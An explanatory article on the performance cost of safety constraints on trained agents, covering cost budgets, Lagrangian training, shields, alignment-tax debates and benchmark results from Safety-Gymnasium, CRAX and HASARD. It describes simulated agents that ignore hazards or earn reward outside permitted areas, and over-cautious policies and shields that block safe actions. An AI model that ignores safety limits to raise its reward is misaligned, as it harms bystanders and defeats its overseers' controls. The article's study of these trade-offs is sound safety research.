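# Competitive pressure and the performance cost of safety constraints on trained agents

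## Safety constraints on trained agents and what their performance cost means

A safety constraint on a trained agent is a rule, limit or penalty that keeps the agent from actions its designers judge too harmful or too uncertain, however much reward those actions would bring. Engineers put such constraints on robots and vehicles, and more recently on software agents that send emails and run programs. A constrained agent usually finishes fewer tasks or takes longer over them. Since developers sell agents largely on what they get done, the size of this performance loss affects whether they keep a constraint once a rival leaves it off. When an agent's score drops after someone adds a constraint, the drop combines several losses with different causes, and safety itself may account for only a small share of it.

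### The robot and the yard

For example, a delivery robot at a depot might carry parcels from a warehouse door to a row of vans, with workers crossing the yard between them all day. The robot's fastest route is straight across the yard. Going around the edge takes longer, but the robot would meet almost nobody.

The robot is an agent, a system that chooses actions in sequence to reach a goal. Several times a second it reads its sensors and then speeds up, brakes or turns. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks the next action from the sensor reading. During training, a program gives the agent a numerical reward after each action, such as one point for every parcel that reaches a van. The return is the total reward over an episode, which for this robot is one shift. Researchers often give later rewards less weight. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement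 Learning via Shielding*, define the return as the sum of γ^t · r_t over all time steps t, where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. In reinforcement learning, the agent begins with no knowledge of the yard, tries actions, and shifts its policy towards those that led to a higher return.

Nothing in that procedure accounts for the workers. If the reward counts only parcels, a near miss doesn't lower it, and a policy that brushes past people at full speed outscores one that waits for them. Training can produce a reckless robot even if nobody wants one. If slipping between two forklifts saves four seconds, the robot moves more parcels per shift by doing so, and training reinforces the behavior.

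Simulated agents routinely behave this way. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) introduces eight simulated tasks for testing agents under limits on harm. In one, a small rolling agent has to reach a series of goals in an arena with hazard zones. An agent trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm that ignores the hazards, went straight through them between goals. In another task, the agent was rewarded for circling at a set radius, and at the hardest level the PPO agent spent the entire episode circling outside the permitted area.

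A designer could write the harm into the reward, for instance by subtracting 50 points per collision, but would then have to guess how much weight to give collisions relative to delivered parcels. The robot will keep colliding with things if the penalty is too low, and may never leave the warehouse if it is too high.

Agents that plan ahead also tend to overestimate the results of the options they choose. Such an agent predicts the result of several routes and takes the one with the highest predicted score, so errors in its predictions affect its choices, and it favours routes whose scores are too high. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that ten routes are each truly worth 80 points, and that the agent's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 95. With a hundred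 routes, it will average about 105. The agent always acts on the highest estimate, so on average it gets less than it predicted, and the gap grows with the number of options. For the robot, this matters most in a corner of the yard on which it has little data. Its prediction that the corner is empty may be close to a guess, and if that guess is too favourable, the robot is more likely to choose a route through the corner.

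### Budgets, shields and pessimism

Engineers have three main ways of holding such an agent back.

A cost budget is an upper limit on the expected amount of harm per episode, counted separately from reward. For example, a parcel depot might allow a robot a certain number of near misses per hundred shifts. The robot is then trained to maximize return within that limit, so the designer doesn't have to say how many parcels a near miss is worth.

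A shield is a component outside the policy that blocks or replaces actions that could lead to a forbidden state. For example, if a robot's network outputs a command to move at full speed while someone is in the way, the shield brakes. Alshiekh and colleagues wanted their shields to interfere as little as possible, forbidding an action only where it could endanger safety.

Pessimism means scoring a plan below its estimated value in proportion to how uncertain the estimate is. For example, a pessimistic robot lowers the score of a route through an unfamiliar area and chooses a slightly slower but familiar route instead.

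The same ideas apply to language-model agents, which act by sending commands, known as tool calls, to other software. A tool call might search an inbox, delete a file or pay an invoice. A guardrail works much like the shield: it checks a proposed call before it takes effect and can block it, change it or return it to the model for another try.

### Four parts of performance cost

The performance cost of a constraint is how much worse an agent performs with it than without it. Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π. If an agent follows policy π₀ without the constraint and π₁ with it, the measured cost is J(π₀) − J(π₁). This difference is easy to compute but hard to interpret, as the robot example shows. All the figures below are invented.

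| The robot's situation | Return | Points lost at this step | Name of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 100 | | |
| Best possible policy that keeps clear of the workers | 92 | 8 | Unavoidable loss |
| Policy that training actually found under the constraint | 75 | 17 | Learning shortfall |
| The same policy with an over-cautious person detector added | 70 | 5 | Over-blocking |

Without a constraint, the robot speeds across the yard and earns a return of 100. Under the best policy that obeys the constraint, it crosses when the yard is empty and goes around when it is full, earning 92. The unavoidable loss is the difference in return between the best unconstrained policy and the best policy that obeys the constraint, which here is 8 points. This part can never be negative, because an agent without the constraint could also use any policy that obeys it.

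Training, however, doesn't find the best careful policy. Early on, the robot ran into trouble whenever it entered the yard, so it learned to go around the edge every time, even at night when the yard is deserted. This policy scores 75, while the best policy that obeys the constraint scores 92. The 17-point difference is called the learning shortfall.

The depot then fits a detector that halts the robot whenever it registers a person nearby. Parked trolleys and long shadows also trigger the detector, so the robot stops when it doesn't need to, and its return falls to 70. This loss, called over-blocking, arises when a constraint forbids safe actions.

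Only 8 of the 30 points the robot lost are due to safety itself, but the depot manager sees the total and concludes that safety reduces performance by 30 per cent. Better training and a better detector could in principle recover the other 22 points without putting any worker at more risk. Removing the constraint recovers all 30 but puts everyone at more risk, and a manager who looks only at the total can't tell these remedies apart.

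The table leaves out the running cost, which is the extra time, computation or human attention that a constraint uses while the agent works. The detector may need a second processor, and somebody may have to restart a robot twice a shift after it freezes in front of a trolley. Some of this lowers the return. For example, a processor that drains the battery shortens the shift, so fewer parcels arrive. The return doesn't include the wages of the person who restarts the robot, so the depot has to add them separately.

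For real agents, nobody knows the best return possible under a constraint. Researchers can train many constrained agents and take the best one, but a better training method may always find a better policy, so estimates of the unavoidable loss tend to be too high. Tomilin and colleagues tested three constrained training methods on a task where an agent pushes a block towards a goal, and the methods earned returns of between 25 and 34. When the researchers lowered the setting that limits how far each update may move the policy from 0.3 to 0.1, all three rose to about 81, with the harm limit unchanged. Attributing the original results to the constraint would have overstated the loss it caused by around 50 points. On the hardest level of a walking task, they also found overly cautious policies that caused much less harm than the limit allowed. Agents did better when they first learned to walk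 without any limit and then trained under one.

The unavoidable loss can also be small in tasks that look dangerous. In the arena with the hazard zones, the PPO agent reached 33 goals in one episode by driving through everything. An agent trained with CRPO, an algorithm that switches to reducing harm whenever estimated harm exceeds the limit, steered around most of the hazards and reached 31 goals, about 6 per cent fewer. This suggests that avoiding hazards can reduce performance only slightly, but it is a single illustrative episode, and the CRPO agent still touched a few hazards, so it doesn't show how much performance would be lost under perfect safety.

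Shields over-block partly because of how engineers make them. Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield in advance from a simplified model of the agent's surroundings, and the model must err on the side of caution for the guarantee to hold. They give the example of a car heading for a cliff. The shield must slow the car long before the edge, before anything has gone wrong, because braking later would not stop it in time. If the model is imprecise about how well the brakes work, the shield must act even earlier, and it will stop some cars that would have been fine.

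The measured cost of a constraint can be negative because it compares two policies that training actually produced, whereas the unavoidable loss compares two ideal policies and is never below zero. Suppose the unconstrained robot had learned badly, getting stuck in collisions so often that it never found a good route, and had reached only 65. The constrained robot, at 70, would then have performed better even on parcels alone. A constraint can raise the score when it steers training away from mistakes the agent would otherwise have made, or when it stops a planning agent from relying on its least accurate predictions.

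### What the baseline leaves out

The unconstrained robot's score of 100 counts only parcels. Suppose it also hits a person or a van 0.4 times per shift on average, while the constrained robot never does. If each collision costs the depot the equivalent of 50 parcels in repairs, claims and lost time, the unconstrained robot is worth 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 80 per shift, and its lead over the constrained robot shrinks from 30 points to 10. At 75 parcels per collision, both robots are worth 70. Above that, the constrained robot is worth more, even though it is badly trained and overly cautious around trolleys. A score that ignores harm overstates the unconstrained robot's value, and so also overstates how much value is lost by adding the constraint.

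This correction depends on who pays for the collisions. If injured workers bear the cost, the depot's own accounts still show a figure close to 100, and a manager who reads only those accounts will think the constraint is expensive.

The circling agent in CRAX is an extreme case of the problem, since it earned all of its return in a place where it was not supposed to be. Tomilin and colleagues treat PPO's return as a rough indication of what an agent can earn when it ignores safety, and their summary credits a method with a win only where it earned the highest reward while staying within the harm limit. When they compare how quickly the constrained methods learn, they exclude PPO from the reference score, arguing that dividing by the score of a method that ignores the limit would push every constrained method's score towards zero on tasks where safety greatly reduces reward. This makes sense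 for ranking constrained methods against each other, but a developer who wants to know how much performance the constraint takes away needs the unconstrained agent in the comparison, with its harm counted against it.

On the easiest level of two walking tasks, the PPO agent stayed within the harm limit without being instructed to, so the constraint changed nothing. But on one of these tasks, where a humanoid has to move forward under a low ceiling, SAC, another learning algorithm that ignores harm, exceeded the limit. Whether a limit restricts behavior therefore depends on the agent as well as the task, and the same limit may greatly reduce one agent's performance without affecting another's.

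A baseline can also be too weak, which makes a constraint seem to reduce performance less than it does. Jan Leike, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, notes that users easily preferred OpenAI's InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow instructions, to the raw model it came from. On average, people preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to a raw GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when the raw model had a few worked examples in its prompt. Measured against the raw model, this training improved performance. But a competitor would sell an equally helpful model with fewer refusals rather than the raw model, and Leike points out that the comparison leaves out content restrictions, which may have a performance cost of their own. The useful baseline for studying competition is the same agent without the one constraint at issue.

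### "Alignment tax" and "safety tax"

People who write about AI safety usually call these losses a tax. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* traces the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, and says the researcher Paul Christiano made the term popular. The entry on the subject at the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, lists a page by Yudkowsky dated 22 February 2017 on the development time that alignment adds, and a talk by Christiano dated 3 April 2020. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites Christiano with the year 2019 and credits him with the "safety tax", which it defines as the marginal cost of deploying a system aligned with human values over an equivalent unaligned one. Most writers now use "safety tax" and "alignment tax" to mean the same thing, and *Alignment Tax*, by markovial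 and Dakara, treats them as synonyms. It describes a range from no tax, where aligning a system loses nothing and nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one, to a maximal tax, where aligning the system destroys all its usefulness.

"Alignment tax" and "competitiveness" both cover more than performance cost. Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates the performance a model loses from the money and effort spent aligning it and from the delay before release. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* makes a similar division from the market's side, according to whether a safe system can keep up in performance, cost and date. Performance cost covers only how well the agent works once it is in use. Leike also proposes measuring lost performance by the extra computation the safer model needs at the time of use to get back to the old score. If it has to write two answers every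 time and keep the better one, the tax is 100 per cent.

That conversion shows the commercial problem, because extra computation directly raises the bill. Leike thinks that even a 10 per cent performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers who use a model through a programming interface can easily switch suppliers. If he is right, a constraint like the depot robot's, at 30 per cent, could not compete, and even its unavoidable 8 per cent is uncomfortably close to his figure. Arbital's *Technical and social approaches to AI safety* describes one solution, in which a single careful project stays so far ahead of its rivals that it can use a safe but inefficient system.

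The market may not always penalize safety constraints. Jensen and colleagues note that the tax may be low or even negative where buyers reject unsafe products. They give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless the cars were very safe and performed very well. They add that the maker can still face a trade-off when deciding whether to enable self-driving only on motorways or also in city streets. Allan Dafoe's research agenda, quoted at length in a post titled *AI governance*, leaves open whether companies will have enough incentive to build safe systems. They may already have it, as they do with bridges; they may gain it after a few accidents lead to lawsuits and regulation; or profit and overconfidence may keep working against safety.

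## Limits on expected harm: how much reward simulated agents lose

A limit on expected harm restricts how much harm an agent causes on average. Agents trained under such a limit have kept almost all of their reward in some simulated tasks and lost all of it in others. In a few tasks, they earned more reward than agents without a limit. Developers can also use the mathematics of the limit to calculate how much extra reward they could gain by allowing slightly more harm.

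### Return, harm and the limit

Researchers usually describe the problem as a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on what happened earlier. The constrained version adds a second number at every step, which measures harm, and an upper limit d on its expected total. (Most papers call this number "cost". Here it is "harm", to keep it apart from the performance cost.)

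Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, define the feasible policies as those whose expected harm stays at or below the limit, and the best policy as the feasible one with the highest expected return. If J(π) is the expected return of a policy π and C(π) is its expected harm, the problem is:

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

If there are several kinds of harm, each has its own limit. Tomilin and colleagues, who built the CRAX tasks, call this the most widely used formulation in the field.

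The limit applies to an average, so if the depot allows its delivery robot one near miss per shift, a robot that has three on Monday and none on Tuesday or Wednesday meets the limit. Unlike a shield, the limit does not block particular dangerous actions.

### What one more near miss is worth

Suppose the robot could cross the yard more often, and so deliver more parcels, if the depot tolerated more near misses. Let the best possible return with h near misses per shift be 100 − ½(4 − h)², for h between 0 and 4 (the formula is invented). With no near misses the return is 92, as in the earlier example. Without a limit, the robot would end up with four near misses and a return of 100. With a limit of one near miss, its best possible return is 95.5.

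Training algorithms usually can't solve the constrained problem directly, so many of them turn the limit into an adjustable penalty. They replace the return with

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is a number that is never negative. It sets how many points the agent loses for each unit of harm above the limit. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, describe how training alternates between two updates. The algorithm first holds λ fixed and changes the policy to increase L. It then adjusts λ in proportion to the overshoot, so that λ rises if the agent causes more harm than the limit allows and falls if it causes less:

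λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d))

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. For the depot robot, let η be 0.5 and let λ start at 0. With no penalty for harm, the robot has four near misses per shift, three over the limit, so λ rises to 1.5. The robot then does best with 2.5 near misses, because beyond that point another near miss adds fewer than 1.5 parcels. This is still 1.5 over the limit, so λ rises to 2.25, and the robot cuts back to 1.75 near misses. The process settles at λ = 3 and one near miss per shift.

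At that point, λ is also the rate at which the best return rises as the limit is relaxed. Raising the limit from 1 to 1.1 near misses raises the best return from 95.5 to about 95.8 parcels, a rate of 3 parcels per near miss.

The same relationship holds generally. Let V(d) be the best return under the limit d, and let λ* be the value at which the multiplier settles. If the agent can randomise between policies and at least one policy stays strictly below the limit, then V(d) is the maximum of J(π) − λ*(C(π) − d) over all policies, safe or unsafe. Now consider the best policy under a different limit d′. Its return is V(d′) and its harm is at most d′. It can't exceed the maximum, so V(d′) − λ*(d′ − d) ≤ V(d), which rearranges to

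V(d′) − V(d) ≤ λ*(d′ − d)

Loosening the limit therefore raises reward by at most λ* per unit of harm, and tightening it lowers reward by at least λ* per unit. Both rates approach λ* as the change shrinks, wherever V is smooth.

λ* is therefore the rate at which a developer gains reward by loosening a limit. If a near miss loses the depot the equivalent of two parcels in claims and time, a limit of one is too strict from the depot's point of view, because each additional near miss adds almost three parcels. The depot would profit by loosening the limit until λ* falls to two, which happens at two near misses per shift. If only the workers bear the harm, the depot would profit by loosening the limit to four near misses per shift.

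A developer can watch this number during training. The code library that Ji and colleagues released with their tasks logs the multiplier, but the logged value only approximates λ*. It moves up and down as training corrects overshoots, and it reflects the policies that the algorithm has found, which may be much worse than the best ones. Zhao and colleagues also note that the method has no theoretical guarantee that the trained agent will meet its limit.

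### Speed limits in Safety-Gymnasium

Some of the clearest early measurements come from tasks in which Ji and colleagues limited an agent's speed. They rewarded six simulated bodies, including a four-legged ant, a swimmer and a humanoid, for moving faster, but also calculated harm from their speed. PPO with the adjustable penalty (PPO-Lagrangian) reduced harm by 98 per cent and reward by 45 per cent compared with ordinary PPO. The loss of reward ranged from 28 per cent for the humanoid to 56 per cent for two of the other bodies.

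Most of this loss was probably unavoidable, since the limit restricted what earned the reward. Ji and colleagues tested eight constrained methods on these tasks and found negligible differences between their rewards. If the methods had been learning badly, their rewards would probably have differed more.

Rewards differed more on the navigation tasks, where robots had to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes among randomly placed obstacles. PPO-Lagrangian's reward ranged from 98 per cent of PPO's to below zero. On one box-pushing task, a constrained method called RCPO earned 5.3 times as much reward as PPO while staying within the safety limit, so PPO had evidently not learned to push the box well. The limit may not explain RCPO's higher reward, because not all of these methods use the same underlying learning rule. Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem in GUARD by building all their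 constrained methods on the same one.

### Losses that grow with difficulty in HASARD

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) presents six tasks built in the engine of the video game Doom, each with three levels of difficulty. The agent sees the scene through a first-person camera, and an episode lasts one minute. In Remedy Rush, the agent collects health items and must avoid harmful ones. In Collateral Damage, it fires rockets at distant moving enemies with neutral characters nearby. In Precipice Plunge, it climbs down a cave and is hurt by long falls. In Armament Burden, it carries weapons back to a starting zone and causes harm by exceeding its carrying capacity.

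The researchers trained every agent for 500 million steps and repeated each run with five random seeds. Of their constrained methods, PPO-PID met the limits most reliably. It works like PPO-Lagrangian, except that it sets the multiplier from the current overshoot, the accumulated past overshoot and the overshoot's rate of change, which dampens the swings.

| Task | PPO, level 1 | PPO-PID, level 1 | Change | PPO, level 3 | PPO-PID, level 3 | Change |
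|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remedy Rush | 50.78 | 38.19 | −25% | 53.16 | 13.51 | −75% |
| Collateral Damage | 78.61 | 43.27 | −45% | 34.86 | 14.51 | −58% |
| Precipice Plunge | 243.42 | 231.53 | −5% | 487.17 | 54.02 | −89% |
| Armament Burden | 9.68 | 8.99 | −7% | 1.99 | 2.78 | +40% |

In three of the four tasks, the constrained agent lost a larger share of its reward at the hardest level. This is clearest in Remedy Rush, because PPO earned about the same reward at both levels. Level 3 starts with 80 harmful items instead of 40, and has a third as many small health items and long periods of darkness. An agent that ignores harm can run through everything and still collect plenty of health items, but an agent that must avoid harmful items can't safely run around in the dark. PPO picked up about 68 harmful items per episode at this level, and PPO-PID picked up about 5.

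In Precipice Plunge, the change comes from the cave's layout. At level 1, the cave has a staircase with steps too low to hurt the agent, so the safe way down is almost as good as jumping. At level 3, the rows of pillars are much further apart and move up and down. The PPO agent jumps and is injured, while the PPO-PID agent gets only a short way down.

Tomilin and colleagues also trained agents with a fixed penalty for harm, which amounts to choosing λ by hand. On level 1 of Remedy Rush, raising the penalty from 1 to 2 points per harmful item reduced harm from about 6 items to almost none, but it also reduced reward from 18.30 to zero. A penalty that is slightly too high can therefore make an agent useless, and a developer who sees that result may blame the safety requirement when the problem is the size of the penalty.

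### When the limit raised reward

Armament Burden is the exception in the table. Tomilin and colleagues write that PPO sets the upper bound on reward in all environments, but their results for this environment contradict that. At level 2, PPO earned 4.24, PPO-PID earned 5.50 (30 per cent more), and the agent with the fixed penalty earned 7.59 (79 per cent more). At level 3, four of the five constrained methods earned more than PPO, but the fixed-penalty agent earned almost nothing.

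This is probably because overloading slows the agent down. Once the weight it carries exceeds its capacity, its speed falls in proportion to the excess, so an agent carrying one and a half times its capacity moves at half speed. The harm signal comes as soon as the agent is overloaded, but the reward comes only when it delivers the weapons. A limit on harm therefore discourages a mistake that also reduces deliveries, and does so much sooner than the reward would.

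Overloading also slows the agent at level 1, but PPO still did slightly better there. A heavy load is a bigger problem at the harder levels. Level 2 adds obstacles that the agent has to jump over, and level 3 adds worthless items that weigh it down and acid pits that it may not be able to jump across with a full load.

Another experiment supports this explanation. In a stricter version of level 1, the agent drops everything it is carrying as soon as it exceeds its capacity. PPO then learned to leave the heavy weapons alone, without any harm signal, and earned a reward of 13.97 instead of 9.68. An unconstrained agent can learn to carry lighter loads if the consequences of overloading come quickly enough. A better unconstrained learner would presumably match the constrained agent. But for a developer whose learner carries too much, removing the limit would reduce both safety and performance.

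Differences of 30 or 40 per cent are quite uncertain with five seeds. In CRAX, the 95 per cent confidence interval around the average score extended about 22 per cent either way with five seeds, and 40 per cent with three. Several constrained methods beat PPO at both levels, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

### Safe agents and winning agents in CRAX

CRAX makes a broader comparison, testing seven constrained methods on eight tasks at three levels, with ten seeds. Tomilin and colleagues set the limit at 25 units of harm per episode. PPO-Lagrangian met it in 23 of the 24 combinations of task and level (96 per cent) and exceeded it by only 0.3 in the other. But it had the highest reward of any safe method in only 2 of the 24. P3O and FOCOPS had the highest reward in 8 and 6, although they met the limit less often, in 71 and 83 per cent of combinations.

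PPO-Lagrangian often did worse because it kept harm far below the limit. On level 2 of Point Goal, where a small agent visits a series of goals among hazards, it earned a reward of 16.7 and caused 7.3 units of harm. FOCOPS earned 73.3, more than four times as much, by letting harm come close to the limit of 25. A developer who had tried only PPO-Lagrangian would have greatly overestimated how much the limit reduces reward.

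On level 1 of the same task, the limit reduced reward only slightly, as in the single episode described earlier. Over ten seeds, PPO-Lagrangian earned 34.3 on average, 6 per cent less than PPO's 36.6, while harm fell from about 100 units to 25. On a speed-limit task with a humanoid, however, PPO-Lagrangian lost 55 per cent of the reward at the easiest level, in line with the results from Safety-Gymnasium.

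Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35. It adapted to each limit, and its reward fell as the limit became tighter. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 lost substantially more reward than loosening it from 25 to 35 gained. This is expected from the inequality above, in which λ* is the most reward that loosening can gain per unit of harm and the least that tightening can lose. A developer with a strict limit therefore has the most to gain from relaxing it slightly, and gains less from each further relaxation.

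### How much of the loss is due to the limit

These percentages combine the unavoidable loss with the learning shortfall, and several results show that the shortfall can be very large.

The simplest case is level 1 of Walker Pathway, in which a two-legged agent walks along a path with hazard zones. It is one of the two CRAX tasks where PPO met the limit even without a constraint, so any constrained method could have learned the same policy. P3O earned 11 per cent more reward than PPO, while FOCOPS earned 89 per cent less. FOCOPS's whole deficit was therefore learning shortfall.

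The order in which agents train on easy and hard levels also matters. In HASARD, Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-PID on level 3 of Remedy Rush for 300 million steps, and it earned a reward of 6.65. Another agent, trained for 100 million steps on each of the three levels in turn, earned 18.82, nearly three times as much for the same total training. It caused slightly more harm, 4.90 units instead of 3.89, which suggests that the first agent had been too cautious to use its full harm allowance. In Collateral Damage, the same change raised reward by a third with no increase in harm. Heatmaps of an agent's movements on level 1 of Remedy Rush show that it first learned a risky strategy, then reduced its harm by hardly moving, and only later learned to collect items safely. On a hard level, training may end before the agent gets past the cautious stage.

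In CRAX, such a curriculum improved results on several of the hardest tasks but not on Point Goal. Starting from an agent trained without any limit was riskier. When the constrained methods started this way on a task where a robot arm reaches for a target, all but one exceeded the limit.

Ordinary training settings can affect reward more than the limit does. In the block-pushing task described earlier, three constrained methods reached about 81 points once training was set to change the policy less with each update. PPO earned 64.5 with the original setting. PPO-Lagrangian scored 59 per cent below that figure before the change and 26 per cent above it afterwards. The second comparison is unfair to PPO, which Tomilin and colleagues did not retrain with the new setting. The first is unfair to PPO-Lagrangian if the original setting happens to suit PPO better. A developer who spends years tuning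 an unconstrained agent and then adds a limit without retuning will make the comparison unfair to the constrained agent in the same way.

Better perception also raises reward. When Tomilin and colleagues replaced the camera image in Armament Burden with one that gave each type of object its own colour, agents trained with PPO-PID earned 21 per cent more reward at level 2 with about the same harm.

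A person also played the HASARD tasks, ten episodes for each, which gives a rough idea of what a safe player can achieve. On level 1 of Remedy Rush, the player scored 51.04, slightly more than PPO, and picked up about a tenth as many harmful items. On level 3, the player scored 36.91 and caused less harm than PPO-PID, which scored 13.51. PPO-PID trailed PPO by 39.65 points at that level, and the player's result suggests that at least 23 of those points, or 59 per cent, were recoverable. The player did better partly through strategy. For instance, none of the trained agents learned to look consistently for the night-vision goggles that lie on the ground at the darker levels. The comparison slightly favours the player, who could use all the game's controls, while the agents had a reduced set.

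In other tasks, the player's scores give less reason for optimism. PPO-PID matched or beat the player on the first two levels of Collateral Damage and came close on the third, so those results don't suggest that its losses were easy to avoid. On level 3 of Precipice Plunge, the player scored 104.62, almost twice as much as PPO-PID but 79 per cent less than PPO. It may be impossible to get down that cave quickly without getting hurt.

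### From simulators to products

These percentages do not predict what a company would lose by adding a limit to a product, partly because the researchers designed the tasks to make safety difficult. Tomilin and colleagues chose HASARD's default limits by experiment to pose a substantial challenge, and CRAX's tasks deliberately put earning reward in conflict with avoiding harm. The tasks also kept the surroundings fixed, whereas the owner of a real depot could reduce the unavoidable loss without changing the agent, by painting a lane for the robot or sending workers another way.

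Simulated points also have no fixed value in money. Collecting 25 per cent fewer health items doesn't equate to losing 25 per cent of revenue. A customer might not notice if a robot delivers 5 per cent fewer parcels, but might cancel the contract if the robot arrives after the vans have left. Harm from a virtual poison bottle has no fixed value in money either, since it leads to no lawsuits. The multiplier therefore expresses a trade-off in points per unit of harm, and a developer would have to convert both into money before using it to make a decision.

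Harm during training also has no real consequences in a simulator. P3O learned faster than PPO-Lagrangian and PPO-PID on five of CRAX's eight tasks at level 1, but on almost every task it exceeded the limit by more during training than the other methods tested. On the humanoid speed-limit task, its average overshoot during training was larger than the limit itself, although the finished agent met the limit. A company that trains robots among real people would have to count that harm, and might prefer a slower method.

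Real machines also have to interpret sensor data. Most of the CRAX results come from agents that receive exact measurements of their own movements and of nearby hazards. When Tomilin and colleagues gave agents camera images instead, the constrained agents earned less reward and had more trouble staying within the limit, and even PPO learned nothing useful on five of the eight tasks. Ji and colleagues warn that their results may not transfer well to complex real applications, and that their tasks leave out the safety needs of people working alongside machines. People work alongside the robot in the depot's yard, and a limit on average harm would still allow it to hit one of them occasionally.

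## Shields: blocked actions, faster learning and lost reward

A shield is stricter than a limit on average harm because it blocks every action that could lead to a forbidden state. Agents often learn faster with a shield, since they spend no training time on accidents, but they lose reward when it blocks actions they need. They may also never learn which actions are dangerous, so removing the shield after training can make them less safe and less capable.

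### How engineers build a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues explain the construction with a 100-litre hot-water tank. An agent opens and closes the inlet valve and must learn to keep the heater's energy use low. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in every second while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out every second whether it is open or closed.

The engineers start with a safety rule that the tank must never overflow or run dry, and that the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. They write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold now, next or always, so that a program can check it against any sequence of events.

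They then make a coarse model of the tank that records how the water level can change after each action but leaves out probabilities and energy use. With the valve open, for example, the level can rise by 0 to 2 litres in a second. The model has to include everything the real tank can do, though it may include things the real tank never does.

A program combines the rule and the model into a game between the agent and its environment. The agent chooses the valve setting, and the environment chooses how the level changes, within the range the model allows. The environment wins if it forces the agent to break the rule. The program starts with the set of all states in which the rule holds. It then removes every state where no action is certain to keep the agent in the set. Each removal can leave other states without such an action, so the program repeats the step until nothing changes. The remaining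 states form the winning region, where the agent can obey the rule forever, whatever the environment does. The game for the tank has 602 states, and most of them are in the winning region.

The shield allows an action only if that action is certain to keep the agent in the winning region, so it stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once opened, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, and up to 6 litres can flow in during that time, which would bring 93 litres to 99, just below the limit. When the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because 3 litres could drain out while the valve is closed for three seconds.

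Engineers can put the shield before or after the agent. A shield placed before the agent gives it a list of allowed actions to choose from. A shield placed after the agent replaces only its unsafe choices, so it also works with a finished agent that was never designed for a shield.

### Minimal interference and crude models

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields interfere as little as possible. A shield blocks an action only if, in at least one environment consistent with the coarse model and everything observed so far, the action would carry some risk of breaking the rule whatever the agent did afterwards. A shield that allowed such an action could not guarantee safety in every environment the model covers.

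But the agent works in only one of those environments, where the action may be harmless. If the pipe to the tank never delivered more than 1 litre per second, the agent could safely open the valve at any level up to 96 litres. A shield built for 2 litres per second would still block it from opening the valve above 93 litres. The proof of minimal interference does not rule out this over-blocking. A cruder model covers more environments, so the shield has to block more actions.

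A model that leaves out something the environment can do is worse than one that blocks too much. If the pipe could deliver 3 litres per second and the model excluded this, the shield would let the agent open the valve at 93 litres, and the tank could overflow. The safety guarantee does not cover this case, because the agent counts as winning the game once the environment does something the model excludes. Engineers who are unsure about the pipe therefore have good reason to assume a high flow and accept some over-blocking.

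Shields cost the agent less reward when their models are more accurate. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes shields that update their model while the agent works. In one example, the shield lowers its estimate of a vehicle's braking distance as it gathers observations, so the agent can drive more aggressively. Switching off the updates produced worse policies in every example. None of the shielded agents reached an unsafe state, with or without updates, so in these tests the fixed shields' extra caution reduced reward without preventing any unsafe states.

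A more precise shield also intervenes less often. In *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (2024), a shield called Aegis needed 313 interventions on average to keep the systems safe, a third fewer than the 473 of an earlier shield, which often intervened unnecessarily. Fewer interventions don't always mean more reward, partly because each intervention puts the agent on a new path that may have its own hazards.

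### Why agents can learn faster behind a shield

In many training tasks, a crash ends the episode. An untrained agent crashes early and often, so it rarely gets far enough to learn what earns reward. Carr, Junges and colleagues measured this in a maze with hidden traps in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022). An agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With a shield, it couldn't crash, and random moves took it to the exit after about 47 steps. The shielded agent therefore had successes to learn from almost immediately.

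Shielding can also let the agent learn about several actions at once. Alshiekh and colleagues used Q-learning, in which the agent estimates how much reward each action will lead to in each state. Their agent could submit a ranked list of up to three actions, and the shield carried out the first safe one. If all three were unsafe, the shield chose a fourth, and the agent could update all four estimates after a single step. An unshielded agent would update only one estimate per step, and might have to crash to learn that an action was unsafe.

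In theory, an agent can still learn the best policy that its shield permits. The environment and the shield together form another Markov decision process with fewer actions, so an algorithm that is guaranteed to find the best policy in ordinary processes will also find it in this one. That policy may be much worse than the best safe policy if the shield blocks safe actions as well as unsafe ones.

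Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in four domains:

- **Grid worlds.** A robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order, avoiding walls and either bombs or a moving opponent. Shielded agents tended to learn faster, and only unshielded agents ever had negative rewards. On the smaller grid, an unshielded agent with a large penalty for unsafe actions never reached the top score, although the shielded agent did.
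- **Driving.** A car had to drive clockwise around a block. The shielded car learned faster and never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.
- **Water tank.** Agents with and without a shield both found the best policy, but the shielded agents found it much sooner.
- **Seaquest.** In this Atari game, a submarine collects divers and has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield enforced rules about when to surface, and the score stayed the same.

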